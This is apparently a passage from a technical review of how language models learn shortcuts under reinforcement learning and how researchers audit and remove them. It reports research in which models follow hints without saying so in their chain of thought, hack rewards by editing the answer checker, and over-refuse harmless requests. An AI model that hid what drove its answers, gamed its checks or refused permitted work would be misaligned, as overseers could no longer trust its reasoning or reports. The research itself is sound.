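Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, would be much less work as a way to check which rule it follows. A reader of the juice-box response would notice that the answer contradicts the reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't mention position.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim about the right answer, and checked whether models acknowledged the hints that influenced their choices. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning rewarded models for using hints, the models came to rely on them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

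Turpin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with seven kinds of cue, including a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion and metadata that seemed to leak the answer. In 90% of the training questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, which the reward favoured. The other 10% had no cue, and the reward favoured the correct answer. Since the reward was wrong on most prompts, this is reward hacking rather than shortcut learning in the narrow sense, but an auditor still has to work out which rule the model follows.

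After GRPO, the cues determined the model's answer more than 99% of the time. The model acknowledged this in only about 11% of those cases, so 88% of its responses followed a cue without acknowledging it. When the model was trained to resist cues before GRPO, it still learned to follow them, and the share of responses that did so without acknowledging it rose to 99%.

Turpin and colleagues got a better result by first training the model on examples of reasoning that openly acknowledged a cue. After the same reinforcement learning, the model acknowledged 94% of its uses of cues that the examples had not covered, and only 6% of its responses followed a cue without acknowledging it. But it also mentioned cues almost every time, whether or not they had changed its answer, so an acknowledgement was weaker evidence that the cue had affected the answer. This training also has to come before reinforcement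 learning, so it can't help someone audit a model that didn't receive it.

More recent reasoning models acknowledge hints more often in some tests, but the rates depend heavily on how researchers count acknowledgements. Young gave six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, acknowledgement averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method, which accepted certain key phrases and sent the remaining cases to three other judges, gave 82.6%. For hints that quoted a professor, the rate was 53.9% with the Sonnet judge and 97.3% with the second method. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor as acknowledgement, while the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

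DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier score. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the model may have changed, so the increase isn't evidence that models have become more candid.

Some apparent concealment may also be noise, because Young counted a hint as influential whenever the model switched to the hinted answer. Models acknowledged hints about their own supposed earlier answer least often, at 35.5%, but these hints changed only 650 of nearly 6,000 answers. If 2% of answers would have switched to the hinted option by chance, the hint did not cause about 120 of those 650 switches, and the models had no influence to acknowledge in those cases.

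An audit's results also depend on which text the auditor can read. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates models' thinking from the answers that users see. An auditor reading only the answers would miss more than half of the cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of those cases, neither the thinking nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

Young's hints are also an easier test than a learned shortcut, because a model that sees a professor's opinion for the first time may have to reason about whether to trust it. A model that has been rewarded thousands of times for choosing A doesn't need to reason about position. If a model acknowledges using a cue, an auditor can test that cue, but not mentioning a cue is weak evidence that the model has no shortcut.

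### Whether internal representations reveal a shortcut

A probe can find information in a model's activations that never appears in its reasoning. But the model may not use a feature that a probe can decode. For example, a model might represent whether a film review is in capital letters and still judge it by its content. The model uses the feature only if changing it, in the prompt or in the activations, changes the response.

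Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tries to distinguish the two by comparing probes. One linear probe predicts the correct label and another predicts the spurious feature. Each probe has a list of weights, which defines a direction in the space of activations. If the weights are $w_c$ and $w_s$, their *entanglement* is

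$$\left|\cos(w_c, w_s)\right| = \frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_c \rVert\,\lVert w_s \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they lie along the same line. Singh hypothesizes that high entanglement in a model's later layers indicates harmful reliance on the spurious feature.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on correct labels, not rewards. In one task, negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lowercase. When 99% of the training examples followed this pattern, Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. Gemma, which lost less accuracy, had the higher entanglement, at about 0.31 to 0.34 compared with about 0.26 to 0.28 for Llama.

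Two other shortcuts are a harder test of the entanglement measure. In one, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". In the other, the words shared by two sentences predicted whether the first implied the second. Singh treats the speaker labels as easy to decode but mostly harmless. For Llama, however, accuracy was 30 points higher on reviews with the helpful speaker labels than on reviews without them, while the gap for shared words was 15 points. Entanglement was roughly 0.1 to 0.15 in both tasks, so it did not identify the more harmful shortcut.

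The probes for the film reviews were also fitted on only 100 examples, far fewer than the number of weights in each probe. Many different directions can then separate the examples perfectly, and the angle between two probes may depend on which one the fitting procedure finds for each.

Singh also penalised entanglement during training. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy without the shortcut rose for capital letters and shared words but not for speaker labels. All four gains, across two models and two tasks, were exactly 10.0 points, an odd coincidence that is a reason to replicate the experiment.

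Nobody appears to have tested this measure on a policy trained with rewards. It might work less well there, since *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* found that reinforcement learning changed a model's internal features much less than supervised fine-tuning did. Singh also didn't run a more direct test of whether the model uses the spurious feature, which would be to remove the feature's direction from the activations while the model responds and check whether the response changes. If an auditor already suspects a particular cue, counterfactual pairs are simpler and don't require access to the activations.

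## Changing the training data: how many counter-examples, and when

If an audit shows that a model writes praise after "A movie review:", the obvious remedy is to add prompts like this one to its training data. The developer must then decide which of the four groups to enlarge, by how much, and whether the additions can wait until after the main training run.

### Which prompts to add

The next table compares five ways of composing the film prompts. It assumes that a correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and that the "both" and "neither" groups share the remaining prompts equally. The entries follow from the definitions of the rules, not from an experiment.

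| Training prompts | Wrong rules that still earn full reward | Best average reward without detecting "film" |
|---|---|---|
| both and neither only | $s$, "$t$ and $s$", "$t$ or $s$" | 1.00 |
| 10% s-only | "$t$ and $s$" | 0.90 |
| 10% t-only | "$t$ or $s$" | 0.90 |
| 5% s-only and 5% t-only | none | 0.90 |
| 25% from each group | none | 0.50 |

Adding only t-only prompts, such as "Film review:", may leave the original fault in place. A model that writes praise whenever it sees either the noun "film" or the article "a" is right on all of these prompts but still wrongly writes praise after "A movie review:".

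Adding both s-only and t-only prompts rules out every wrong rule in principle, but a model may not respond to a small loss of reward. Any wrong rule gives the wrong answer in at least one group of prompts, so its minimum loss is the smallest group's share of the data. This minimum is 0.05 when s-only and t-only prompts each make up 5% of the data, and it reaches its highest possible value, 0.25, when all four groups are the same size.

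Equal groups also remove the incentive behind the collapse that GPT-2 showed when $p$ was very high. Praise and criticism are each right half the time, with or without the article, so a model that can't detect the noun gets an average reward of 0.5 whatever it does. Learning to detect the noun then adds another 0.5, compared with at most a third when the developer adds only s-only prompts.

Balancing does not make the target easier to detect, though. If GPT-2 can't count spaces, balanced data would stop rewarding it for following the hyphen, but its average reward would stay near 0.5. Other features also remain unbalanced. If the "film" prompts all came from one website and the "movie" prompts from another, the websites' writing styles would still predict the reward in all four groups.

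### Sampling rare counter-examples more often

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, of which 4,950 are in each of the both and neither groups and only 100 are s-only. Instead of writing new prompts, the developer can draw the 100 more often. To raise their share from $p$ to $p_{\text{new}}$, each one has to appear $w$ times for every appearance of an ordinary prompt, where

$$w = \frac{p_{\text{new}}\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-p_{\text{new}})}$$

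For a share of 10%, $w = (0.10 \times 0.99)/(0.01 \times 0.90) = 11$. The next table shows what one pass requires, where a pass is one in which every ordinary prompt appears once.

| s-only share | Appearances of each s-only prompt | s-only prompts drawn | Length of the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 521 | 10,421 |
| 10% | 11 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 20% | 24.8 | 2,475 | 12,375 |
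| 50% | 99 | 9,900 | 19,800 |

At 10%, the extra computing is modest, but all 1,100 counter-examples come from the same 100 film reviews, so the model sees each review 22 times in two passes. It might learn to write criticism after those openings and keep following the article everywhere else. The developer can check for this by holding back some of the 100 s-only prompts, but that leaves fewer to train on.

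Repeating an example is less wasteful when training with rewards than with labels, because the model samples new responses each time. If it writes the rewarded criticism 1% of the time, one group of eight responses has a 7.7% chance of including a success. Eleven groups have about a 59% chance, assuming the model doesn't change in the meantime.

The developer could instead draw each s-only prompt once and multiply its contribution to the loss by 11. This requires less sampling and gives about the same total update on average. In a typical pass with GRPO, however, about 92 of the 100 prompts would produce no success and so no update, and the other eight would produce updates 11 times the usual size. Drawing the prompts more often spreads the total update more evenly.

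No weight can fill an empty group, so if the data contain no t-only prompts, the developer still has to write some.

### An early result from a video game

Researchers had seen a small share of varied training cases change what an agent learned, before anyone tested this on language models. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train neural networks from scratch on images from CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so going to the coin and running to the end earned the same reward.

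When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, though they still dodged enemies competently. In one test, the agents could pass through the wall at the end, and they kept moving right all 114 times they reached it. PPO's value function was highest at positions just before the wall. The agent's policy and value function had therefore learned different shortcuts, and moving the coin exposes both.

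An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so collecting it in many levels doesn't necessarily show that the agent has learned to seek it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that switched at random between moving right, jumping to the right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The agent may have done better because it avoided monsters and lava.

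Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got a similar result by spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of every level. Their agent then found coins anywhere, even in places where it had never seen one.

A shortcut was harder to remove in a maze task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then widened the area in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large. One possible reason is that heading for the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese, so each of these counter-examples penalizes the shortcut only slightly.

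These agents had no pre-training and acted in a game, so the 2% figure is not a guide to how many prompts a language model needs. Later experiments in small mazes showed that it doesn't carry over to other games either.

### Minimising the worst regret

To re-weight prompts by hand, a developer has to know which ones are counter-examples. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose training that looks for them automatically. It uses *regret*, the gap between the reward a policy can expect and the most that any policy could expect in the same situation. For a policy $\pi$ in situation $\theta$, with expected reward $V$,

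$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

When 1% of the prompts in the film case are s-only, the shortcut gets an average reward of 0.99 and the intended rule gets 1. The shortcut's regret is 0 on "A film review:" and "Movie review:" but 1 on "A movie review:". The two rules therefore differ by 0.01 under a method that maximises average reward, but by 1 under a method that minimises the worst regret.

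Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into two theorems. Real training stops short of the best policy, so they assume that it finds some policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and counter-examples make up a share $\alpha$ of the training situations. Failing on every counter-example therefore lowers a policy's average reward by at most $\alpha$, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may stop at a policy that fails on all of them. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, because it assumes nothing about which rule the learner finds easier.

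In the second theorem, an adversary picks the situations where the policy has the highest regret, and the policy trains on them. If the policy can observe which situation it is in, it can achieve zero regret in every one. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of situations the adversary could have picked, however rare they were in the original data.

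An adversary that looked for low reward instead of high regret could choose mazes with no route to the cheese. Every policy scores 0 on those mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them and their regret is 0.

The experiments trained agents with PPO in three grid worlds. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so an agent can do well by collecting every key it sees, but this wastes time when keys are plentiful. The table gives the approximate share of counter-examples at which ordinary training on randomly drawn levels began to produce the intended behaviour.

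| Grid world | Shortcut | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | go to the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | go to the dish on which the cheese usually sits | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | collect more keys than needed | 10% |

The regret-based methods keep a store of the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and train on levels drawn from it. One, a form of prioritised level replay, can store only levels drawn from the ordinary training data. Another, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all these methods worked with 1% counter-examples, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three worlds at every positive share of counter-examples tested, down to 0.001%.

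To find the exact best possible reward on each level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to solve the level with a separate algorithm, which is rarely possible outside a small maze. The practical alternative is to estimate it from the highest reward the agent has earned on that level. In Keys and Chests, the agent seldom did well by chance on the counter-examples, so this estimate was too low. ACCEL performed worse than ordinary training when it used the estimate.

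The methods also depended on finding some counter-examples. When the training data contained none, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create them. Maps of individual agents' performance showed blind spots where an agent failed to reach the cheese even after regret-based training. The regret-based runs also took about twice as long as ordinary ones.

A language model could run into the same problem with estimated regret. If it has only written praise after "A movie review:", its best reward on that prompt is 0 and its current reward is 0, so its estimated regret is also 0. The method would skip exactly the prompts that the model gets wrong. In the film case, the developer knows that full reward is possible, so they could set the maximum to 1. Doing the same for mathematics problems would fill the store with ones the model can't solve.

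Even a perfect adversary helps only if the reward is correct on rare cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but note that real rewards may be wrong in such cases.

### Adding counter-examples after the main training run

A developer who finds a shortcut in a finished model will usually want to train the model further instead of starting again. This doesn't always remove the shortcut. When Mishra and colleagues gave their models extra training on unbiased questions, only some of them lost the habit of choosing option A.

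A simple model of training suggests why waiting is costly. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and average reward $r_i$, the whole mixture has average reward $\bar R$, and training changes only the weights. Under their assumptions, the balance between two policies changes at the rate

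$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R) - w_j\,(r_j - \bar R)$$

If the data contain no counter-examples, the intended rule and the shortcut earn the same top reward, and the right-hand side becomes $(w_i - w_j)(r_i - \bar R)$. This favours whichever policy already has more weight, so training on ambiguous data widens the initial gap as long as the mixture also contains worse policies.

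Now suppose the mixture contains only the intended rule and the shortcut, with a share $p$ of counter-examples. The rate in favour of the intended rule becomes $2p\,w_t\,w_s$, where $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the two weights. If the rules start with equal weight, the intended rule reaches 90% about nine times sooner than if it starts at 1%. (This last calculation is not in the paper.)

Barzdukas and colleagues also built such mixtures in real language models, mainly Gemma 3 1B. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model two policies. One, Alice, answered questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused those labelled "Distribution: B". The other, Bob, did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions with label A then raised accuracy on that label from 40% to 63% and lowered it on label B from 40% to 0%. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had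 the knowledge it needed to answer them.

In another experiment, the labels were years. The model learned three policies, each of which answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused any from later years. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at 0. Similarly, a developer who repairs each failure as it appears could find that each repair works only on the cases it covers.

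However, the experimenters built these failures in. None of the three policies ever answered a 2027 question, so reinforcement learning had no answers of that kind to reinforce. The result shows that a conditional rule can survive two later rounds of training, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which learned rules persist through later training when the experimenter doesn't build them in. Their agents were small image-processing networks in mazes, not language models. In each stage, an agent trained for 3 million steps to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage and 96 had two, and no two agents trained on the same sequence of objects. They then gave each agent pairs of objects, many of them new, and recorded which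 object it reached first.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did, and agents were drawn most strongly to crosses. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on red diamonds that preferred red things to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found a preference for colour in a similar test, where an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent prefers seems to depend on the particular objects and the kind of network.

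After a second stage of training, agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's new features. A shortcut could block a better rule in the same way if its cue stays in the later data and keeps predicting the reward.

This persistence is less surprising given that the second-stage mazes for these 108 agents contained only the new object. Agents never lost reward for going to the old object, so the second stage supplied no counter-examples. Brown and Young trained one agent per sequence, with a single random seed.

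The order of the stages mattered less than their content. Brown and Young used a larger set of 298 agents to fit a model that predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer. It was right in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that didn't use the order of the stages was right in 87.1%, and one that used only the last stage was right in 77.3%. Reversing the order could still change an agent's preferences considerably when the two objects shared a feature.

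A later training stage that doesn't use correct answers is an even less reliable remedy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested methods that train a language model to agree with its own outputs. The models first learned a shortcut for judging restaurant reviews through supervised fine-tuning on data in which mentions of "ambiance" correlated with certain ratings. The correlation was absent from the test data. Consistency training reduced reliance on such cues in 50% of 173 runs, the rate expected by chance.

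Two other methods train on pairs of prompts, one with a cue and one without. Training the model to give the same answer to both prompts lowered the error rate by an average of 13.2 points, while training it to have the same internal activations raised the rate by 9.5. Neither method significantly improved or significantly worsened more than half of its 20 runs. The first method treats the model's answer to the prompt without the cue as correct, so it can help only where that answer is right.

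## Changing the reward or the model's representations

Adding counter-examples helps only if the reward scores them correctly. Before changing the training prompts, a developer should therefore check whether the reward gives higher scores for the spurious feature or merely fails to distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule.

To check a suspect feature of the response, such as its length, the developer can score two versions of a response that differ only in that feature. Checking a feature of the prompt takes four scores. For the film labels, the developer would score the same praise and the same criticism after both "A film review:" and "Film review:". A scorer that adds 0.1 to every response after "A film review:" does little harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and PPO's value function learns to predict the bonus. The reward favours the shortcut only if the article changes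 the gap between the scores for praise and criticism.

When a reward model overrates some kind of response, more prompts don't help. With the usual penalty for drift, the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 to long responses and $\beta=0.05$. The best policy then multiplies the odds of a long response over an equally good short one by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and does so on every prompt. (The numbers are invented.) Counter-examples can still help, but they have to go into the reward model's training data, as comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response.

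### Repairing a reward model

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The *margin* $m$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The standard Bradley–Terry method treats $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ as the probability of that preference and minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$. If the preferred response is usually longer, the model can widen the margin by giving longer responses higher scores.

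Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a repair called PRISM that handles several such features at once. It has three steps:

1. Measure each response's shortcut features. Programs measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10.
2. Calculate how similar the two responses in each pair are on these features, as a number $K$ between 0 and 1.
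3. Train on $-\log\sigma(m-\lambda_1 K)$, plus $\lambda_2$ times the squared correlations between the reward and each feature in the batch.

Subtracting $\lambda_1 K$ gives more influence on training to pairs that the features can't explain. The increase is only about 10% at most, since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1 (a calculation from the formula). The correlation penalty is more direct, but it can also remove legitimate preferences. Extra length sometimes makes an answer better, and helpfulness is a particularly odd feature to suppress.

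On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, PRISM scored 87.8 with Llama-3 8B. Ye and colleagues report 83.6 for a standard reward model, but its four category scores average 84.7, so PRISM's gain is about 3 points. The best earlier fix they compared scored 87.0. The scores PRISM gave responses had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while a standard model's scores correlated strongly with length.

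Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, don't specify features to decorrelate. Their method tests each training pair on the reward model as it trains:

1. Before training, a program rewrites the preferred response by stripping its formatting, cutting repetition or neutralising its tone. It discards versions that change too much, and in mathematics and code it must keep every number.
2. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the rewritten versions against the rejected response.
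3. The sensitivity $s$ is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty for each rewrite that reverses the preference.
4. The pair's loss gets a weight of $\max(0.1,\,1-s)$.

If removing the bullet points from a response lowers its margin from 1.2 to 0.5, the pair gets a weight of 0.3. But the weight depends on the absolute change, so a pair whose margin falls from 10 to 9 gets the minimum weight of 0.1, even though the formatting accounted for only a tenth of its margin.

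The next table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, another test with pairs of responses. In its Hard comparisons, the worse response has the more attractive style, so a model that judges by style scores below the 50% expected from guessing.

| Reward model | All comparisons | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 72.2% | 49.8% |
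| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 74.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRISM | 71.0% | 46.9% |

DynaCF's gains are largest where style is misleading, as they should be for this kind of repair. PRISM had the highest overall score in its own comparison, but five of the twelve other models beat it on the Hard comparisons, one of them scoring 53.0%. The rows for PRISM and DynaCF aren't directly comparable because the models and training data differ.

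When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, lower than with standard training. At that point the reward model has learned neither what people prefer nor its shortcuts, so the scores pick out the wrong pairs. Updating the sensitivities frequently fixed this but added about 12% overhead to training.

Neither paper trained a policy with PPO or GRPO against the repaired reward. Ye and colleagues used their reward model to choose the best of eight responses and to label pairs for DPO, and reported higher win rates in both cases. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested only the reward model. Online training optimizes much harder for whatever the reward still overrates, so a reward model that improves by a few points on a benchmark may not be enough to keep a policy from learning shortcuts.

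### Training a policy to ignore words and formatting

When the reward is sound, the intervention has to change what the policy learns. The penalty for unnecessary tool calls is an intermediate case, since it added a distinction that a correct reward had left out. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests. The target feature is harmful intent. They identify sensitive words such as "exploit" and the chat template (the fixed markers that surround a user's message) as spurious features.

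To find the words that most influence refusal, the method masks each token of a harmful request in turn and measures how much the probability of refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing these words, and a helpfulness reward penalises the model for refusing them. These requests are s-only prompts whose words are selected by measuring their effect on the model instead of by guessing.

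For the template, they use a consistency term. The model writes a response to the full prompt, and if a judge rates it safe, training also raises the probability of the same response when the model's attention to the template is blocked.

The table shows the results of GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The template gap is how much more often the model resists harmful requests with the template than without it.

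| Training | Template gap (points) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 6.5 | 74.3% |
| with harmless requests using sensitive words | 12.9 | 28.7% |
| with template consistency | 2.6 | 70.0% |
| with both | 3.6 | 31.0% |

Correcting only the word cue cut needless refusals by more than half but doubled the template gap. The same shift appeared early in the run that used both corrections. The template gap climbed to about 65 (presumably percentage points) in the first 40 steps, before the consistency term took effect, and then fell quickly.

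Liu, Sun and colleagues interpret this as the model moving from one shortcut to the other. The evidence is suggestive but has gaps. Their ordinary GRPO run also relied on the template in its first 40 steps, so the early peak may not be due to the word correction. Most of the increase in the final gap came from one of the three benchmarks, StrongReject, where the gap rose from 6.8 to 21.1 points. With supervised training, the word correction raised the average gap only from 12.8 to 14.4 points. Correcting the template slightly reduced needless refusals, so the model did not shift from the template shortcut to the word shortcut.

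The full method also worked on a 14-billion-parameter model, where it cut the template gap from 11.7 to 3.7 points and needless refusals from 42% to 20%. The results for Qwen3-4B are harder to attribute to shortcuts learned from rewards, because its gap was already 13.8 points before safety training and was still 13.5 after ordinary GRPO.

High refusal rates alone don't show that a model is responding to sensitive words. If nearly all the prompts in the ordinary run were harmful, always refusing would have earned full reward, much as always writing negative text did for GPT-2 when counter-examples were common. In that case, adding harmless prompts of any kind might have helped. A comparison with harmless requests that lack the sensitive words would show how much the choice of words mattered.

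The model also resisted 97.7% of attacks across three types, compared with 92.7% after ordinary training. Liu, Sun and colleagues argue from this that the model isn't using some third shortcut, but the result shows only that these attacks rarely broke whatever rule it follows.

### What a second spurious feature changes

Cruz and colleagues planted only one spurious feature at a time. If the "film" prompts also came from longer reviews, and the added "A movie review:" prompts from shorter ones, a model could stop relying on the article, use review length instead, and earn full reward on every counter-example. A test for reliance on the article would then show success even though the model had switched to another shortcut.

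The extractability hypothesis makes a prediction for this case. After counter-examples remove one cue, the relevant comparison is between the target and the easiest cue that still goes with the reward. If the word cue takes 100 bits, the formatting cue 150 and the target 400, removing the word cue raises the ratio only from 0.25 to 0.375. The model should still prefer a shortcut. (These numbers are also invented.)

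A threshold measured with one spurious feature, such as the 1% of counter-examples that was enough in the film task, is therefore likely to be too low for data with several. The test set also has to grow, because a target and two spurious features define eight groups of prompts instead of four. An experimenter who corrects one feature should measure reliance on the other before and after.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

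Instead of adding prompts that contradict a cue, a developer can stop the model from using it while it trains. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many simpler features, and pick out those that represent the unwanted concept. If $v$ is the direction of such a feature, scaled to length 1, training replaces each activation $h$ with

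$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

This removes the part of the activation that lies along $v$. Training can't strengthen a rule that depends on that direction, so it has to strengthen a different one. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the removal.

Casademunt and colleagues tested the method in supervised training on tasks where more than one rule fitted the data. It removed reliance on a spurious gender cue, but worked only in some versions of a second task, where the model had to attend to one of two questions. The method needs no counter-examples, so it could be useful when nobody can write them. However, the developer has to know which concept to remove, and the model may also represent that concept in other directions. A model that can no longer use the article could also start relying on another cue, as the safety-trained models apparently did.

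*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method for training with rewards that doesn't require naming a concept. It penalizes drift in the model's predictions of the prompt's tokens, instead of the usual penalty on its responses, which leaves the responses free to change. On three tasks where ordinary training led to hacking in up to 100% of responses, the method kept the rate under 3%, with equal or better accuracy on the true objective.

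Those tasks had flawed rewards, so the result may not carry over to shortcuts. A penalty that keeps the model's representation of the prompt close to its starting point would also preserve any advantage the spurious feature had at the start. If the model has to learn to detect the target, as GPT-2 would have to learn to count spaces, the penalty could even hinder that learning.

### Asking for the shortcut in the training prompt

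*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Because the instruction already leads the model to take the shortcut, training should put little pressure on the model to take it without the instruction.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a spurious correlation by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. One of the instructions was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

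The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, averaged over at least ten runs. Instructions about an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse, so merely changing the prompt between training and testing doesn't explain the benefit. Instructions that made the untrained model rely more on ambiance also tended to work better, with a correlation of 0.90.

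Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of why this should be so. Let $T^*$ be the level of the unwanted behaviour in the training data and $T_s$ the level that the instruction produces before training. The change in the behaviour without the instruction is then

$$k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ measures how well training under the instruction carries over to prompts without it. If the data show the behaviour at a level of 90 and the untrained model shows it at 20, ordinary training raises it by 70. With an instruction that already brings it to 80, training adds only $10k$. In a toy experiment with traits such as playfulness and brevity, $k$ was usually close to 1. The same formula predicts a side effect, which also occurred: an instruction that asked for playfulness also raised empathy, and so stopped the model from learning empathy from the data.

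All of these experiments used supervised training. *Inoculation Prompting* left reinforcement learning to future work, and the later tests with reinforcement learning concern reward hacking, not spurious features of the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a number puzzle in which a model can cheat by altering the program that checks its answer. Two Qwen models trained with an instruction hinting at this loophole cheated almost every time during training, but hardly ever once the instruction was removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites other work in which inoculation protected only partially under reinforcement learning.

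There is a reason to expect trouble when the reward allows a shortcut. Suppose the film data contain no counter-examples, and the training prompt tells the model to write praise after "A" and criticism otherwise. A model that obeys earns full reward every time. With rewards of 1 or 0, every advantage in GRPO is then zero, so the model doesn't learn the shortcut, but it doesn't learn to follow "film" either. The restaurant reviews avoided this problem because ambiance only narrowed the rating to two or three values, and the labels still taught the model to read the review. (This argument is an inference from how GRPO works, not a reported result.)

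Inoculation may also leave behaviour in the model that a prompt can bring back. When Wichers and colleagues told the inoculated review model to use ambiance, it did so more than a model trained without inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious, still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with a new token that users can't type. On their main tasks, typing the original English instruction then produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time, compared with 12% to 32% for an inoculation method that used English. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. An audit of an inoculated model should therefore include prompts that resemble the inoculation instruction.

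### Testing whether extractability causes the preference

Most of these interventions change whether a model uses a feature, not how easily the model can detect it, so they don't causally test the extractability hypothesis.

The restaurant experiment came close by accident. Its prompts listed the concepts in each review, and Wichers and colleagues note that these tags made the correlation easier to learn. They also ran a version without tags, but it used food instead of ambiance, so either change could explain a difference in results. Concept ablation manipulates detection directly, but it removes the feature entirely, and a model can't learn to follow a feature it can't detect. This leaves open whether a moderate change in extractability shifts the preference while both features remain detectable.

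Cruz and colleagues' digit task would suit the test that Lovering and colleagues suggested, in which extra training makes the target easier to detect. When the target was whether the first digit equals the last, its MDL was more than three times that of the spurious feature, the presence of a 2, so there is plenty of room to lower it. Increasing and decreasing sequences have no obvious prior connection with either feature. The experiment could run as follows:

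1. Make several copies of the starting model and give each a different amount of extra training in answering two questions about a string: whether its ends match, and whether it contains a 2. The answers should use tokens that play no part in the main task.
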